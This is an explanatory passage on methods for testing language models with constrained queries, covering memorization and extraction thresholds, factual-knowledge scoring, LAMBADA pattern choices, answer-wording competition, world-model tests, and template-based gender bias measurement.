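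The importance of near-copies varies with the text and the model, so a tester can't correct an exact-copy result by multiplying it by a standard factor. In the median extracted passage of *Gatsby*, the exact text made up about 28% of the total for Llama 2 7B, and less for the larger models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on several editions with different spelling and punctuation. For OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia, the median share was only 0.03%. For Pythia, another family of open models, the exact text's share in extracted Enron emails rose sharply with model size.

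### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A model can assign a passage a probability that is far too high for unseen text but still too low for anyone to obtain the passage by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found this in a large-scale test of whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each book from the training data with one that the same author published after the training cutoff. They set the threshold for each book at the highest probability of any 50-token passage in the later book.

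Quotations first had to be removed from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly seen. After the quotations were removed, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

| Book | Share of the text above the threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
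| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold. The contrast is good evidence that the method detects something other than an author's style. Unlike the Wikipedia test, however, this test has an unknown false-positive rate, because the threshold comes from a single book whose passages overlap. The right-hand column is therefore safer to cite, since it leaves a wide margin in case the threshold is somewhat too low.

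Few of these passages pose a practical risk of extraction. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone sending a thousand requests per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted exactly, and at least 18.7% can be extracted with up to five edits. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that has a probability above the matched threshold and is nearly certain to be extracted within a realistic number of attempts.

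The same experiment shows a limit of beam search. At the lowest threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, the measured share was 68.5% for exact copies but only 51.5% for near-copies. The second figure should be at least as high, because the near-copies include the exact text, but the search loses passages with very small probabilities. For such passages, the tester should score the exact text separately and use the higher result.

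### After a low result

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues state explicitly that a probability below the threshold is not evidence against memorization. The query used only one prefix, and a longer excerpt, a chapter title or a direct request could raise the probability of the same passage. The 50-token prefix also represents only a user who already has the text just before the passage, not someone who asks about the book without having a copy.

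The limit of five edits excludes most paraphrases. A model that paraphrases a page, or gives a person's phone number in a new sentence, can reveal all the important information in text that is more than five edits from the original. For the phone number, a tester could use a pattern that accepts the number inside any surrounding text. This covers more of the ways the number could leak, but the tester must again estimate the total probability of a very large set of strings.

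Trying more prefixes can reveal memorized text that the first one missed, but it also raises the probability of text the model has never seen. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B repeated 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of unseen ones exactly, so its success is not evidence of memorization. Automated searches for a prompt can fail in the same way. One published method counts a text as memorized if a search finds a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. The second prompt contained several words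 of the remark.

A tester who tries 50 prefixes on each training passage and keeps the best result should do the same for the unseen passages before setting the threshold. If no training passage scores above the threshold, the tester can report that these prefixes did not reveal memorization, along with the decoding rule, the edit limit and the number of attempts per passage.

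## Testing what a model knows

A model can know a fact without having memorized any one sentence that states it, so a test of knowledge can't rely on comparing the output with a single text. The tester has to decide which strings count as right and which wrong answers the model must rank below them. In a regular-expression query, the tester decides much of this when writing the pattern, before the model runs.

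### George Washington's birth date

Kuchnik and colleagues use the birth date of George Washington, the first US president, as their opening example. The correct date is February 22, 1732. The prefix is "George Washington was born on", and the pattern is a date in American order:

`((January)|(February)|…|(December)) [0-9]{1,2}, [0-9]{4}`

The pattern matches 13.2 million strings (12 months × 110 one- or two-digit strings × 10,000 four-digit years), including impossible dates such as "February 99, 0000". The search uses no top-k cutoff, allows every tokenization and returns the most likely strings first. The table shows the top dates for GPT-2 XL and two continuations that the model produces without the pattern.

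| Continuation | Log-probability | Matches the pattern | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| this day in 1732 | −2.9 | no | only on February 22 |
| July 4, 1732 | −3.6 | yes | no |
| November 22, 1732 | −3.8 | yes | no |
| February 22, 1732 | −4.1 | yes | yes |
| a farm | −4.8 | no | not a date |

The model's first choice is wrong, but the right date is in its top ten. Kuchnik and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithms. If the logarithms are natural, the probability is 2.7% for July 4 and 1.7% for February 22.

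A four-option test would have missed this error if all the wrong options came from other years, but caught it if one of them was July 4, 1732. The query shows more precisely what the model has learned, since its top three dates all have the right year but two have the wrong day. The smallest GPT-2 couldn't pick the right date even from four options.

The order of the words probably contributes to the error. In an American date, the model writes the month and day before the year. After "July 4," it may give 1732 a high probability simply because it associates that year with Washington. To measure knowledge of the year separately, a tester could score every date from 1700 to 1799, about 36,500 strings, and compute the share of the total probability that falls in 1732.

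A model that ranks the right answer third is harder to score. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each right answer with each plausible wrong one and define knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If exactly two wrong dates rank above February 22, GPT-2 XL scores more than 99.9999% over the whole pattern, 99.5% (363 of 365 pairs) over the 366 dates in 1732, and zero when the only wrong answers are July 4 and November 22. Gekhman and colleagues warn that randomly chosen wrong answers are often too easy, and they reserve "perfect knowledge" for a model that scores the right answer higher in every pair, a standard GPT-2 XL doesn't meet for this date.

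### What the date pattern leaves out

The model's most likely continuation is "this day in 1732", which is about twice as probable as July 4 if the logarithms are natural. The pattern doesn't match this stock phrase from "on this day" history columns, and a tester has good reason to exclude it because it doesn't name a date.

The pattern also excludes correct answers in other formats, such as "February 22nd, 1732", "Feb. 22, 1732" and "22 February 1732". This could change the ranking if the model usually writes different dates in different formats. If the tester adds these formats to the pattern, the search will list each version of a date separately, because it ranks strings. The tester also has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that name the same date. With five formats, covering the 366 dates in 1732 requires scoring 1,830 strings.

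The pattern accepts Washington's Old Style birth date, February 11, 1731, but a test whose only reference answer is the New Style date marks it wrong. Britain and its colonies used the Julian calendar until 1752 and started the legal year on March 25, so the Old Style date was correct when he was born. The tester has to list every acceptable answer and state which calendar the question assumes, because changing the pattern won't fix the problem.

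### One test, four patterns

The LAMBADA experiment, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, shows how much the choice of pattern can affect a score. Kuchnik and colleagues ran four patterns on the same 500 passages without changing either model. Adamson and Song repeated the test with the smaller model on the first 100 passages.

| Pattern | What it allows | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | GPT-2, replication |
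|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | any run of letters, with optional punctuation | 41.6% | 27% | 35% |
| Words | only words that occur in the passage | 56.6% | 43% | 45% |
| Terminated | a word followed by the end-of-sequence token | 65% | 46.4% | 43% |
| No stop words | the same, without common words such as "it" or "that" | 71% | 52.2% | 48% |

One passage ends with "I can make it there on my own," and the missing word is the name Shane. GPT-2 XL continued with "but" under the baseline, "I" when it had to use a word from the passage, and "thanks" when the text had to end after that word. "Thanks" is wrong but makes sense as a last word. In another passage, about what happened to someone, removing stop words changed the answer from "her" to "Vivienne".

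OpenAI reported 63.24% accuracy for GPT-2 XL on LAMBADA. Kuchnik and colleagues suggest that their 71% may be higher because the first 500 passages are easier, they set up the problem slightly differently, or their search is more thorough. Readers therefore can't use OpenAI's figure to decide which pattern is fair.

In the replication, accuracy fell from 45% to 43% between the second and third patterns. Kuchnik and colleagues say the third pattern adds the end marker to the baseline, which drops the restriction to words from the passage. Adamson and Song say it keeps that restriction, in which case an added constraint lowered accuracy. The difference is only two passages, too few to show that the end marker does harm. It could do so in principle, because each word's score now includes the probability that the text stops there. A right answer can then score below a wrong one if the model assigns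 a low probability to the story ending after it.

### Hints and instructions

Each of these patterns contains something the tester knows about the test. Adamson and Song acknowledge this, describing the patterns as a way to encode knowledge about valid responses in the automaton instead of training the model further. They also note that the missing word appears earlier in the passage in 80% of cases. Limiting the answer to words from the passage therefore makes about one question in five impossible to answer correctly, yet it raised accuracy by 15 points or more in the original experiment. Even a model that guessed at random would do better choosing from the words of one short passage than from the whole English vocabulary.

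A defender of the patterns can reply that GPT-2 never received the instructions. A person who takes the test knows that only the last word of the passage is missing, while the model is given only an unfinished text. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, provide evidence for this reply. They borrow the term "task demands" from developmental psychology, where it means difficulties unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. For example, a child may fail because the question is confusing.

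Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, partly on LAMBADA. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct last word of a passage, first directly after the passage and then after a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next. The correct word generally got a higher probability without the prompt, and the gap was larger for smaller models. When they followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training, its ability also showed up earlier without the prompt. A low score can therefore reflect the format of the test, and this is most likely for weak models such as GPT-2.

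This evidence supports some of ReLM's constraints better than others. On LAMBADA, Hu and Frank changed how they asked the question without narrowing the set of possible answers. The end marker is similar, since it gives the model information that any human test-taker would have. The stop-word filter instead uses a pattern in the answer key, where the missing word is seldom a pronoun. The rise from 41.6% to 65% therefore seems to come mostly from clarifying the task, and the rise from 65% to 71% mostly from giving the model a hint. Restricting answers to words from the passage also gives the model a hint.

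A control experiment could measure how much a hint helps. LAMBADA uses passages whose last word depends on the whole context, not just on the last sentence. A tester could keep the pattern, including any list of words from the full passage, but give the model only the last sentence as a prefix. Accuracy in this condition would show how well a model can do from the pattern and local cues alone, without understanding the passage.

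The choice of pattern affects comparisons between models less than it affects absolute scores. GPT-2 XL beat GPT-2 under all four patterns, by 14 to 19 points. But GPT-2 with the tightest pattern scored 52.2%, well above GPT-2 XL with the loosest. Two LAMBADA scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same pattern.

### Different wordings of the same answer

Even with a fair pattern, the probability a model gives a string depends on more than whether the model treats it as true. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well favour "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Probability that goes to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so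 the right option can lose to "puddle" even if the model has the right concept. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prefix:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prefix)

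For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the neutral prefix is "because". The score measures how much more probable the answer is after the full question than after the neutral prefix, so an answer is no longer penalized for rare wording. The same method could help with Washington's birthday, since July 4 is a famous date and may be likely after any mention of a birth. If the neutral prefix "He was born on" makes July 4, 1732 more than 1.65 times as probable as February 22, 1732, the correction moves the right date ahead of July 4.

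With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction helped on some tests and hurt on others.

| Test | Highest probability | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases about science, and the correction penalizes them for being common. Familiar wording can help identify the correct answer, so correcting for it can discard useful information.

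To show that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. They put each possible reason first, as in "It was 3 AM so", and measured the probability of "the bar closed", which kept the scored string the same for every option. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, although both answers are right. In the reversed order, it stayed at about −12. The overall accuracies are less convincing, because reversal raised plain accuracy for only four of the eight model sizes and lowered it from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest. Competition distorts individual answers, but it may not explain most of the errors.

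Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a simple way to tell when competition can't matter. Let M be the total mass of the listed answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the top two. Other wordings cannot change the winner if

1 − M < p₁ − p₂

If a query has only two options, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, 0.1 of the probability is left for other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach just 0.45, so the first would still rank higher. The Washington query has no such margin. With natural logarithms, the top two dates are only half a percentage point apart, while "this day in 1732" alone has 5.5%, so other ways of writing the dates could reverse the order.

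Raising the total mass makes the check easier to pass but doesn't give the model more knowledge. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six models a prompt with the list of options and one worked example. When the options had letters, they received nearly all the probability. As the mass rose, accuracy fell for two models trained only to predict text (OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie) and rose for two trained to follow instructions (FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003). For instruction-trained models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend listing the options with letters and leaving out the neutral-prefix correction.

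A tester can't list 13.2 million dates in a prompt, but can show the model the birth dates of two other presidents in the required format. This should make completions such as "this day in 1732" and "a farm" less likely without revealing the answer.

### Measuring probabilities or asking the model

A tester can ask the model which string is right instead of comparing the strings' probabilities. For instance, a tester can check whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote those words and ask the model what comes next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two approaches on word prediction, plausibility and grammar in six models. Comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less its results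 agreed with those from comparing probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

The grammar test avoids most of the competition between wordings. The two sentences in each pair, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", differ only in the feature under test, so their length and vocabulary are nearly the same. Answers to factual questions seldom match this closely, and testing facts can give the opposite result.

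Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored the candidates in several ways. One score was the probability of the answer as a string, which regular-expression queries also use. Another was the probability that the model would answer "True" when shown the candidate. This second score beat string probability, with or without a length adjustment, for every model and type of question.

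They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct | String probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
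| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Right–wrong pairs in the correct order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A tester who ranked the strings would conclude that Gemma had stored BMW as the maker of the bus. The probe suggests that the model contains the information needed to reject BMW but doesn't use it when generating an answer. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

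The probe's results need some caution. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, so it is separate from the model it reads, and users benefit only if someone adds it to the product. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, to 23.7% from the 21.2% achieved when the model wrote the likeliest token at each step. In the 9% of cases, the right answer was also the only candidate the model hadn't written itself, and the probe may have reacted partly to that difference. The experiment still makes it hard to treat a low-ranked string as proof that the model doesn't know the answer. A query measures how readily a model writes an answer in a given form, without reasoning first.

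### When an automaton is the answer key

In some domains, an automaton can describe the facts themselves. The rules of a board game or the layout of a city's streets determine which moves are possible from each position, and each position can be a state in the automaton. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses such automata to test whether a model trained on sequences of moves has learned the positions those moves lead to. Researchers call this learned structure an implicit world model.

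The usual test checks whether the model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can pass this test without tracking the state of the board. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

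Checking only the next move can't reveal the problem. Suppose column 1 has room for 1,000 discs and holds 10 on one board and 20 on another. The same moves are legal on both boards until each column receives 980 more discs, which fills the column on the second board but leaves room for ten more on the first. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some sequence of moves always distinguishes two different states of a minimal automaton, but that sequence may be very long.

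Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests that look further ahead. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one history but not the other.

The tested models were trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". The true automaton comes from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

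| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models also gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, so even a check of complete routes would have missed the problem. It appeared when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by randomly replacing some turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time with half the turns replaced, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Adding random errors at the same rate to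 correct routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

General-purpose language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Newer models may do better, but a high solve rate alone would not show it.

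The tests, like reachability, have the weakness of depending on a probability threshold. A language model gives almost every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed only if its probability is above the threshold, usually 0.01. A move with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another counts as an inconsistency. The threshold may also be unfair to the shortest-route models, which should give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. The detour results are stronger evidence because they depend on the directions the models actually give. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences and avoids the threshold.

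A regular-expression query is another way to avoid the threshold. If an automaton describes the legal sequences, another describes the illegal ones, and a tester can estimate the total probability the model assigns to them. In the Connect-4 example, the random model has only about one chance in 94 billion of filling the board without an illegal move, so nearly all its probability falls on illegal sequences. For the taxi models, the tester would also need prefixes that contain detours, since the models seldom made mistakes on ordinary trips. Masking the illegal moves during such a test would make every model appear to know the rules.

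## Testing for gender and other social bias

There is no correct list of the fields of study a model should name after "The woman was trained in", so testers usually compare two groups. They change only the word that identifies the group and measure how much the model's probabilities change. ReLM's gender test works this way. Its results depend heavily on tokenization and sampling, and whether the measured difference should be called bias is a separate question.

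### Men, women and ten fields

Kuchnik and colleagues used this pattern:

`The ((man)|(woman)) was trained in ((art)|(science)|…|(math))`

The dots stand for seven more fields: engineering, medicine, business, humanities, information systems, computer science and social sciences.

They drew 5,000 random matches per gender from GPT-2 XL and compared how often each field of study appeared. When the query used the words up to "in" as a prefix and allowed only canonical tokenizations, medicine, social sciences and art appeared more often for women, while computer science, information systems and engineering appeared more often for men.

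| Tokenizations | Prefix supplied | One-character edits | p-value | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canonical | yes | no | 10⁻²²⁹ | 0.33 |
| canonical | yes | yes | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 0.17 |
| all | no | no | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.10 |

Allowing edits reversed the gender gap for both art and business. In the last condition, most outputs named art, whichever gender came first.

The last row differs from the first in two ways, so the fall in significance can't be attributed to tokenization alone. The paper's appendix includes the missing combination, all tokenizations with a prefix, but gives no p-value for it. Nearly as many outputs named art with that combination, which suggests that the prefix is not what limits how often art appears. The prefix can still affect the gender gap. Adamson and Song ran the query with and without a prefix. Both versions linked women with medicine and men with computer science,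 but the gap for computer science was wider with the prefix.

### Significance and size

The p-values come from a chi-squared test, and each is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model's distribution of fields were the same for both genders. The test statistic, χ², adds up how far each count lies from the count expected in that case. If the sample grows tenfold and the proportions stay the same, χ² also grows tenfold and the p-value falls sharply. A p-value therefore depends on both the size of the difference and the number of samples.

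Cramér's V removes the sample size. For two groups, it is

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the total number of samples. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no field in common. The values in the table are calculated from the published p-values, assuming 10,000 samples sorted by two genders and ten fields. They differ by a factor of about three, while the p-values differ by a factor of 10²¹¹.

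With only 500 samples per gender, the association in the first row would have given a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, almost the same as the last row's. With 50,000 per gender, the much weaker association in the last row would have given about 10⁻²²¹. The published p-values rank the three conditions correctly because the sample size was the same throughout, but they don't show whether any of the differences is large.

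A more readable measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

D = ½ Σ |P(field | man) − P(field | woman)|

In an invented example, medicine makes up 30% of the outputs for women and 20% for men, computer science makes up 10% for women and 20% for men, and the other fields are equal. D is then 0.10, so moving a tenth of one gender's outputs to other fields would make the distributions identical. Since neither D nor V shows which gender gets a field more often, the tester should also list the difference for each field.

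In the first condition, the tester doesn't need to sample, because two prefixes and ten fields make only 20 strings and the model can compute the probability of each. Kuchnik and colleagues note that their sampled results matched the exact conditional probabilities. The exact probabilities have no sampling error, so they don't need a p-value.

### Why almost everything became "art"

Kuchnik and colleagues traced the surplus of "art" to a non-canonical tokenization of "trained" that makes the model more likely to produce words like "artificial". In samples without a prefix, this tokenization appeared ten times as often as the canonical one.

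This explanation is incomplete. Only about 2% of GPT-2 XL's free samples contained any non-canonical sequence, so the model would be unlikely to split a common word like "trained" non-canonically ten times out of eleven when generating freely. The sampling procedure probably inflated that rate.

Step-by-step masking could have done so, although this is an inference from the published descriptions, not a finding of either paper. Adamson and Song describe the bias test as randomly sampling possible tokens according to their probabilities, and neither paper mentions correcting for the probability lost when the pattern excludes tokens at each step.

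After "trained in", English text often continues with the article "a". Of the ten fields, only "art" starts with that letter. If the query allows all tokenizations, the token for a space and an "a" is a permitted first piece of " art". Once the sampler has picked it, the pattern permits only the letters that complete "art", so a sample that would otherwise have read "trained in a hospital" becomes "trained in art". The figures below are invented and assume, for simplicity, that the other first tokens always lead to a match.

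| First token after "trained in" | Probability | Chance of going on to a match | Contribution to total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| " a" | 8% | 0.001% | 0.00008% |
| " art" | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| first tokens of the other nine fields | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The true share of "art" is about 9% (0.2/2.2). Under masking, it is 80% (8.2/10.2), because the sampler counts every "a" as the start of "art".

With canonical tokenization, the sampler cannot reach "art" by first picking a shorter token, because " art" is a single token in GPT-2. Edits may make this possible again, because the pattern then accepts "a rt", with a stray space, and common words one letter away from "art", such as "at" and "act". That would fit the published result, in which the distribution with edits also peaks at art although its tokenizations are canonical. The same mechanism could explain the odd tokenization of "trained",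 because once the sampler picks any short token that can begin the word, it has to complete "trained".

Another possible cause is a missing end marker, which lets "art" match the start of a longer phrase. The bias query as printed has none, although the paper says elsewhere that sampling may require one. Adding one wouldn't have corrected masked samples, though. None of the ten fields begins another, so the end marker would be the only token permitted after "art", and rescaling would raise its probability to one. The marker helps only if the software also weights each sample by the probability that masking removed.

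A small calculation could settle whether the sampler created the surplus of "art". For each gender, the tester scores the ten fields in their canonical form, adds the scores of the tokenizations that split one token, and compares the resulting share of "art" with its share among the samples. If the calculated share is much lower, the surplus came from the sampler.

Kuchnik and colleagues infer that canonical tokenizations capture most of the gender bias. But anything that shifts the outputs for both genders towards the same field makes their distributions more alike. If a sampling fault sent 80% of outputs to art for men and women alike, and the rest followed the earlier example, D would fall from 0.10 to 0.02 with no change in the model. The p-value of 10⁻¹⁸ is therefore weak evidence that the gender gap shrinks when all tokenizations are included.

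### A small automaton learned from the model

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) used the same pattern in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*. Instead of sampling sentences, they used an algorithm to learn a small probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) that imitates GPT-2 under the constraint. Each state in a PDFA has its own probabilities for the next symbol.

A learner of this kind gives the model different beginnings of a text and records the probabilities of the next symbol. Two beginnings can share a state only if they lead to the same probabilities, both immediately and after every continuation. Constraining the model complicates this comparison, because many symbols then have a probability of zero and there is nothing to compare after them. Carrasco and colleagues define equivalence in a way that handles these zeros, and their algorithm learns the automaton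 that results from merging equivalent beginnings.

In such an automaton, "The man" and "The woman" would lead to separate states if gender made a difference, and to the same state otherwise. If the states were separate, the tester could read the probabilities of the fields for each gender from the transitions. Exact sums are also easy to compute when the automaton is small.

The probabilities still depend on the tokenizer. In this experiment, one tokenizer setting determined whether "medicine" counted as one token or as three, whose probabilities were multiplied together. Changing that setting, with the model's weights unchanged, moved the leading field from medicine to art for both men and women.

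The sampling rule probably made the result more fragile. Carrasco and colleagues kept only the two most likely symbols at each step and rescaled their probabilities, which leaves at most two ways to begin the name of a field. A small change in probability can then remove a field from the results. ReLM's bias test used no such cutoff because it could exclude some fields before the comparison starts.

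The switch from medicine to art is a reason to read rankings cautiously, but it doesn't show that the model's bias changed, because the leading field was the same for both genders before and after. A model that puts art first for everyone could treat men and women identically or still have a wide gap between them. A bias test has to compare the genders within each setting and then check whether the result holds when the tokenizer changes.

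### What the template takes for granted

A correctly computed difference may still not measure bias. Kuchnik and colleagues said in their conference talk that ReLM targets "efficient query execution, not query design", so the tester is still responsible for choosing the template.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four widely used bias tests built from pairs of contrasting sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. They treated each test as a measuring instrument, with a concept it is meant to measure and a procedure for turning that concept into a number. They found that the tests often lacked a clear description of what they measured and relied on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

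The ReLM query has similar gaps. Kuchnik and colleagues define bias as a tendency to favour certain groups, but a chi-squared test detects any difference, whichever group it favours. A link between women and medicine counts as much as one between men and engineering, even though the first does little to disfavour women. The test also assumes the two distributions should be equal. Someone who wanted the model to reflect the actual numbers of graduates would need a different standard, and a model that met it could fail the test for equality.

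The results also depend on the list of fields, which contains both "science" and "computer science" but not law or nursing, so the test would miss a gender gap in law or nursing. The tester should also report the total probability of the ten fields for each gender, since they may be only a small part of what the model writes after "trained in".

### Rewording the template

If a template measures a stable association, a reworded version with the same meaning should give a similar result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this on RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks, by rewriting templates from earlier studies. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms or added neutral phrases. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which versions to keep.

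One template linked men or women with character traits. The researchers counted a trait as leaning male if it raised the probability of a male word more than a female one, after correcting for the model's overall tendency toward one or the other.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]. | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]. | 66.5% | 71.0% |
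| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]. | 6.1% | 2.7% |

A tester would report that most traits lean female using "is" but male using "was". The measure can exaggerate this change because it counts only which side of zero each trait falls on. If many traits lie close to zero, a small shift moves them all to the other side. An average difference in probability would show whether the associations themselves had changed much.

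The other tests were less extreme but still unstable. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, Seshadri and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in the gendered word. Of 40 rewritten templates, 13 gave a different result from the original. Nine lost a significant difference between genders, three gained one and one reversed it. Some of these changes may be small shifts across the significance cutoff. In a test of logical inference, changing the sentence from active to passive moved the gap between female and male versions from −0.114 to 0.175, a shift that doesn't depend on a cutoff.

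Rewording a prompt can also change how often recent models refuse to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether two closed models had been tuned to look unbiased only under the published template. It asked them to rate 500 places on topics such as how intelligent the residents are, using that template and four variants. Neither model showed weaker bias with the published template. But when the prompts identified places by coordinates and reversed the rating scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 61% of the questions about intelligence, up from 10%.

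Luna rated nearly every place around 5.0, so its bias score was close to zero. Its ratings for intelligence, morality and attractiveness stayed close together whatever the wording. A score like this is stable, but it is weak evidence of what the model would write in a task where it can't choose the middle of a scale.

### Template scores and realistic tasks

Template tests matter mostly for predicting how a model treats people in use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether they do this for gender and occupation in seven chat or instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. One template test gave the model "{occupation} is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In another, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was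 overwhelmed with clients."

For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for learners of English. The researchers covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men, and classified each text by counting its pronouns. These tasks reverse ReLM's test by giving the model an occupation and measuring the gender.

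Two of their measures would also suit a regular-expression query. For each occupation, let p_m and p_f be the shares of male and female results, which add up to one. Then, averaged over all occupations:

neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

If a model makes 90% of engineers male and 90% of nurses female, neutrality is 0.8 and skew is 0. The model has strong stereotypes but no overall preference for either gender. A third measure records how far the results follow existing stereotypes.

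Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13B version was the least biased on every template test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three measures each), whereas a model picked at random would be expected to be the least biased in three. Lum and colleagues report a similar pattern for Flan-PaLM and conclude that template scores are no better than chance for choosing the least biased model.

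The study makes only nine comparisons among three related models, and they aren't independent because the same stories produced all three measures. The template with "{occupation} is" may also be unusually poor. For example, it measures the probability of "his" after "accountant is", an ungrammatical start that a model will seldom continue with a gendered word. The result doesn't rule out that a better template would predict more.

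More realistic prompts didn't provide a common standard either, because the results for stories, profiles and language exercises agreed little with one another. A good score on bedtime stories wouldn't have shown which model was best for writing profiles. Lum and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each use.

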